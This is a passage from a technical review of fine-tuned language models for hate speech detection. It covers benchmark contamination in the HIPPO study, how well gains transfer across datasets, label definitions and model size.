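Most hate speech datasets have been public for years, so a model may have learned a dataset's posts, or even its labels, during pretraining. This is called *benchmark contamination*. The researchers who built HIPPO consider contamination with the text alone highly likely for social media posts, but find contamination with both text and labels hard to assess.

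They argue that contamination can't explain HIPPO's advantage over the zero-shot prompt, because both use the same original model. That argument is incomplete, since fine-tuning might help a model use labels it has memorised. Suppose a model has seen 300 of 1,000 test posts with their labels. A zero-shot prompt doesn't elicit those labels, and the model gets 75% of all the posts right. After fine-tuning on other datasets, it gets 95% of the 300 right and still 75% of the other 700. Overall accuracy rises to 81% because fine-tuning elicited the memorised labels, although the model is no better at recognising hate.

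ParaDetox is the only HIPPO test set that the researchers are confident was free of contamination, because its organisers had not published the test items. Training on other datasets lowered the ParaDetox score from 48.0% to 46.4%. But the ParaDetox task is to rewrite toxic text, which is so different from the other tasks that the drop may have nothing to do with contamination.

Cheremetiev and colleagues checked the published training details of their embedding models and found no mention of the datasets they tested on. This makes deliberate training on those datasets less likely, but general web text in the training data could still contain them. Researchers have also found that guard models perform much worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. Contamination would produce such a gap, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

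To test for contamination, a researcher could collect posts written after the model's training data ends and have people label them under the original guidelines. If fine-tuning helps much less on the new posts than on the public ones, memorisation may explain part of the gain on the public ones. Topics and slang will have changed, which could reduce the gain too, so older posts that nobody has published would be a useful comparison.

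### Which gains carry over?

Variety in the training data seems to help. Training on seven datasets transferred well in Dang and colleagues' study, while fine-tuning on a single set of memes did not transfer. For Mistral 7B, training on a broad dataset transferred better than training on posts from one extremist forum, but the broad dataset was also nearly four times as large, so size may explain part of the difference. A researcher could separate the effects of variety and size by training one model on 10,000 posts from a single source and another on 10,000 posts from ten sources.

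Training on varied datasets does not make up for disagreement about what the labels mean. HIPPO trained on dozens of datasets but got worse at finding targeted posts because the other datasets defined "targeted" differently. A platform choosing a public dataset should therefore read its annotation guidelines before considering its size. Relabeling 100 of the dataset's posts by hand under the platform's own policy would give a rough estimate of how often the dataset's labels differ from that policy.

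Model size matters most among the smallest models. HIPPO averaged 29.4% with 0.6 billion parameters, 70.3% with 4 billion and 71.7% with 32 billion. The smallest version often failed to answer in the required form. In Girón and colleagues' experiments, four small encoders trained on Measuring Hate Speech averaged between 0.74 and 0.78 AUC on other datasets, while the fine-tuned language models averaged between 0.85 and 0.91. Larger embedding models also transferred better, but their earlier training differed too.

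A definition in the prompt should help with conflicting labels, because it gives the model the information it needs to label the post about the courier firm differently under each set of guidelines. None of these comparisons tested this directly. The HIPPO paper left definitions out, partly because they were not available for many of the datasets. It also points out that a fixed definition could reveal which dataset a post comes from, and the model might then learn how that dataset is usually labeled without using the definition's content. It suggests paraphrasing each definition during training to reduce this risk. Contradictory example training goes further by changing the rule itself.
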